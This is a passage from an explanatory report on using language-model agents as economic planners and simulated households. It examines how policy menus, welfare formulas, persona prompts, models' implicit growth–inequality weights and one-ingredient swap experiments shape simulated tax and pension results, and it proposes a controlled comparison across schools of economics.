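The same planner would also conclude that growth does little for workers. When Regmi and colleagues raised tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, while wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Owners could have changed wages and prices but rarely did. The planner's first conclusion could be used to argue against government spending, and this one for higher minimum wages, but both depend on habits of the simulated people that real people may not share.

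### Policies that are not on the menu

A planner can only choose policies that the software offers. In Chen and colleagues' economy, the planner sets tax rates and an inflation target, and in the *LLM Economist* it sets only tax rates. Neither planner can choose public ownership, price controls or rationing. The *LLM Economist* has no firms or goods, so the state couldn't own firms or cap prices in it.

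Rationing might be a sensible response to the disaster in Chen and colleagues' simulation. In EconAgent, the price of the one essential good rises by at most 10% a month during a shortage, and households buy in random order until the stock runs out. Suppose there are 100 units, and three households want 80, 30 and 30. If the household that wants 80 buys first, the next gets 20 and the last gets nothing. With a limit of 40 units per household, they would get 40, 30 and 30.

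In both EconAgent and the *LLM Economist*, the government also cannot borrow. It divides all tax revenue equally among the people, so the budget always balances, and a post-Keynesian planner could not run a deficit in a slump. When a planner can set only tax rates or an inflation target, its choices cannot show whether the model leans toward markets or central planning.

### Auditing the *LLM Economist*

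The economic assumptions in the *LLM Economist* are mostly in the welfare formula, the starting taxes and the descriptions of the workers. Its example prompts contain no economic doctrine like Chen and colleagues' three principles.

Dividing each worker's utility by income favours low earners, and Saez's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this can raise taxes. Suppose incomes follow a Pareto distribution with parameter 2, the elasticity is 0.25, and an extra dollar adds the same utility for everyone before weighting. The table gives the best marginal tax rate for someone who earns five times the lowest income.

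| Weight on each person | Value of an extra dollar for people above that income | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 100 cents | 0% |
| 1 / square root of income | 45 cents | 52.5% |
| 1 / income | 20 cents | 61.5% |

These rates are an illustration and do not come from the simulation, where workers' utility also depends on income in other ways. Still, a planner with no left-wing leaning could recommend steep taxes simply because they maximized the *LLM Economist*'s score.

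The planner starts from a flat tax or the US schedule, which may bias its results in the opposite direction. In the test with three brackets, it ended with lower rates than the Saez-style alternative in every bracket. Llama 3.1 8B may be biased against high taxes, or the instruction to stick with what worked may have kept its rates close to the starting ones. Starting some runs with rates of 80% would help distinguish these explanations.

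The planner's main reported gain is also measured against US tax law. Congress did not write the tax code to maximize this formula, so a planner that searches for a high score on it has a large advantage over the existing tax schedule, whatever the planner's economic leanings.

The workers' descriptions include explicit opinions about taxes. The researchers publish eleven examples, all written by a language model. Six support higher or more progressive taxes, at least under some conditions: a teacher, a nurse, a union worker, a public servant, a retiree and a software engineer. Four want low or lower taxes for people like themselves: an entrepreneur, a retail clerk, a gig worker and a restaurant owner. A civil engineer accepts taxes if the government visibly spends the money well.

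These opinions affect which taxes score best, because dissatisfied workers lose utility. In one published example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied because he keeps 68 cents of his next dollar, above a target of 65 cents, so a marginal rate above 35% would make him dissatisfied. A simulated town of restaurant owners could therefore have a different "optimal" tax from a town of union workers with the same skills.

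A language model, rather than a survey, supplied the taxpayers' opinions, so they may partly reflect the model's stereotypes of what nurses or shop assistants think. A model's leanings can therefore influence the result through the taxpayers, even if the planner has none.

### What a model's own weights could do

A planner without a formula has to set its own weight for each outcome. If a planner used GPT-4o mini's weights from Chupilkin's scoring experiment, a plan that raised growth from the lower forecast to the higher one would gain 2.9 points, but raising inequality from its lower forecast to its higher one would subtract 14.3. A plan that did both would lose 11.4 points overall, so the planner would reject it.

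If the effect of growth is linear, the plan would need about 7.3 percentage points of extra growth to offset the inequality, which is 5.8 more than the 1.5 it provides. This figure is only illustrative, because Chupilkin did not test forecasts anywhere near that high and the value of growth might well change as growth rises.

The growth needed to offset the same rise in inequality would be different for other models. With the weights Chupilkin measured for a fiscal stimulus, it would be 3.9 percentage points for GPT-4o, 5.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.6 for GPT-4o mini. It would be about 49 for Claude Haiku, whose weight on growth was close to zero. No amount would be enough for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose weight on growth was slightly negative.

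Whether a model's economic leaning changes a simulation's result depends on how close the options are. All five models would reject a plan with 1.5 points of growth, so swapping one for another would change nothing in a simulation that offered only that plan. If the plan had 4.5 points of growth, GPT-4o would accept it and the other four would still reject it.

A numerical goal with regular feedback should weaken this effect. The planner in the *LLM Economist* receives the welfare score of every tax it tries, so even a model biased against high taxes could learn that they score better. A planner that acts only once, on a vague instruction to improve the economy, must rely on its own weights and beliefs.

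### Experiments that change one ingredient

A few studies have held most of a simulation fixed and changed one part. The clearest evidence on how a planner's goal affects the results comes from *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated an ageing population with five different retirement ages. Retirement at 70 kept the pension fund solvent for 15 years longer than retirement at 60 and raised GDP, but it lowered social welfare and utility per person. A planner trying to protect the fund would therefore favour later retirement than one trying to maximize welfare.

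Researchers give planners different goals. In *Economic World Model*, a language model adjusts retirement ages and contribution rates to build up the pension fund, which Mi and colleagues use as a measure of sustainability. In *TaxAgent*, Wang and colleagues tell the planner to balance productivity and equality. If these two planners recommended different policies, we could infer little about their models from the difference.

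*EconGym* also varies the decision makers. Its economy can have a tax authority, a pension authority and a central bank, each run by a language model, a reinforcement-learning program, a rule from economics or a record of real policies. The table shows four of the 33 combinations.

| Taxes | Pensions | Central bank | Years the economy lasted | GDP (billions) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
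| Language model | Language model | Language model | 7 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Saez formula | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 79 | 26.3 | 0.33 |
| Saez formula | Reinforcement learning | Language model | 78 | 30.6 | 0.32 |

(Here the Gini coefficient runs from 0 to 1. The GDP figures seem to be totals for the whole run, so economies that lasted longer have higher ones.)

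The economy with three language models collapsed quickly and was very unequal, but too much changed between the first and last rows to treat this as evidence of an economic leaning. The last two rows are more useful. With taxes set by the Saez formula and the same program running pensions, replacing the reinforcement-learning central bank with a language model raised GDP by 16% and hardly changed inequality. The choice of policymaker clearly affects results in this economy, but the swap doesn't show whether the language model did better because of its views on inflation or because it was more competent.

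Rules from economics did not always work well together either. The Saez formula and the Taylor rule performed better together than separately, but adding a pension rule based on International Monetary Fund guidance gave the weakest overall performance of the six arrangements tested. This is a reason to be careful with prompts like Chen and colleagues', which combine several principles and leave the model to reconcile them.

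Personas can have a large effect. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), eight agents harvest a shared resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. A leader proposes a policy for each cycle, and the researchers varied only how the prompt describes the leader's concern for others. The results below are for GPT-4o instructed to be truthful, averaged over ten runs of up to six cycles.

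| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (aims to maximize the group's reward) | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Altruistic (helps the group even at its own expense) | 181.9 | 5.2 |
| Individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 |
| Competitive (wants more than the others) | 101.2 | 1.1 |
| No leader | 118.1 | 1.9 |

The game and the model were the same throughout, so changing the persona more than doubled the harvest. However, part of this effect came from the leaders' own harvesting rather than their policies. The competitive leader took about 35 units per cycle for itself, roughly a third of the full stock. Selfishness also differs from an economic leaning, since a market-oriented planner and an intervention-oriented one may both want the group to do well but disagree about how.

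Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated interest-rate committee comes closer to testing economic views. Swapping some members' biographies moved the interest rate far more than changing the chair or the committee's formal mandate, which is its stated goal.

But the biographies contain a good deal of economics. The April 2026 prompt for the simulated chair, Kevin Warsh, describes him as a "doctrinal inflation hawk" who thinks current conditions warrant rate cuts, so a vote for a cut would largely repeat the prompt. As with Chen and colleagues' principles, readers can mistake a researcher's text for the model's own judgment.

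Researchers have learned less about planners from changing the underlying model. The swap in the *LLM Economist* may have changed the workers as well as the planner, and different policies could have produced the similar welfare scores. In the earlier example of a worker who earns $1 less for each percentage point of tax, rates of 40% and 60% both raise $24, which is 96% of the maximum. A model that favoured low taxes could therefore get the same score as one that favoured high taxes.

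Other swaps change only the model behind the simulated people. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8 27B with gpt-oss-20b for everyone in their town, median wealth fell by 22.9% and the Gini coefficient rose by 5.8%. But gpt-oss-20b failed at economic actions more than twice as often, so the difference may reflect those failures as much as economic attitudes. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality. *Shachi* also swaps the model behind EconAgent's households. A tax that works well on one model's households may therefore work badly on another's, even with the same planner.

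These experiments show that goals, personas and the choice of decision maker can greatly change a simulation's results. No published experiment seems to have varied a planner's school of economics while holding the economy fixed, so the effect of an orthodox or heterodox leaning on planning results is still unmeasured.

### A controlled comparison

A direct test would change the planner and leave the simulated people, the available policies, the information and the number of attempts alone. The people should run on a different model from any of the planners. The researchers would vary:

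- the planner's model, using four from different developers
- a passage in its prompt, which explains mainstream, post-Keynesian or Austrian economics, or an unrelated subject at the same length
- the goal, which is either a welfare formula with a score after every attempt or a plain request to make people better off
- the economy, with one version where redistribution reduces output and another where it raises output.

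That makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. Ten runs of each would take 640 simulations, as many as Faulkner and colleagues ran, so the test seems feasible. Economists from each school should check the passages, because a caricature of Austrian economics, for example, would not test the school's actual assumptions.

The planner also needs to be able to set policies on which the schools disagree, such as borrowing, price caps, rationing and public employment. If it can set only an income tax, a post-Keynesian passage could do little more than change the tax rate. A random search would again be a useful benchmark.

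Before each decision, the planner should forecast the effects of the policy it is about to choose. This would help researchers separate its predictions from the weight it gives each outcome. The researchers should publish the policies as well as the scores, since very different taxes can receive similar scores.

If the passages move all four models in the same direction, designers can largely set a planner's economic leanings through its prompt. If the models differ after the unrelated passage but converge once they receive scores, their own leanings matter mainly when feedback is missing. If a planner still keeps redistribution low after many attempts and a clear score, even in the economy where redistribution raises output, it is relying on assumptions it had before the simulation began.
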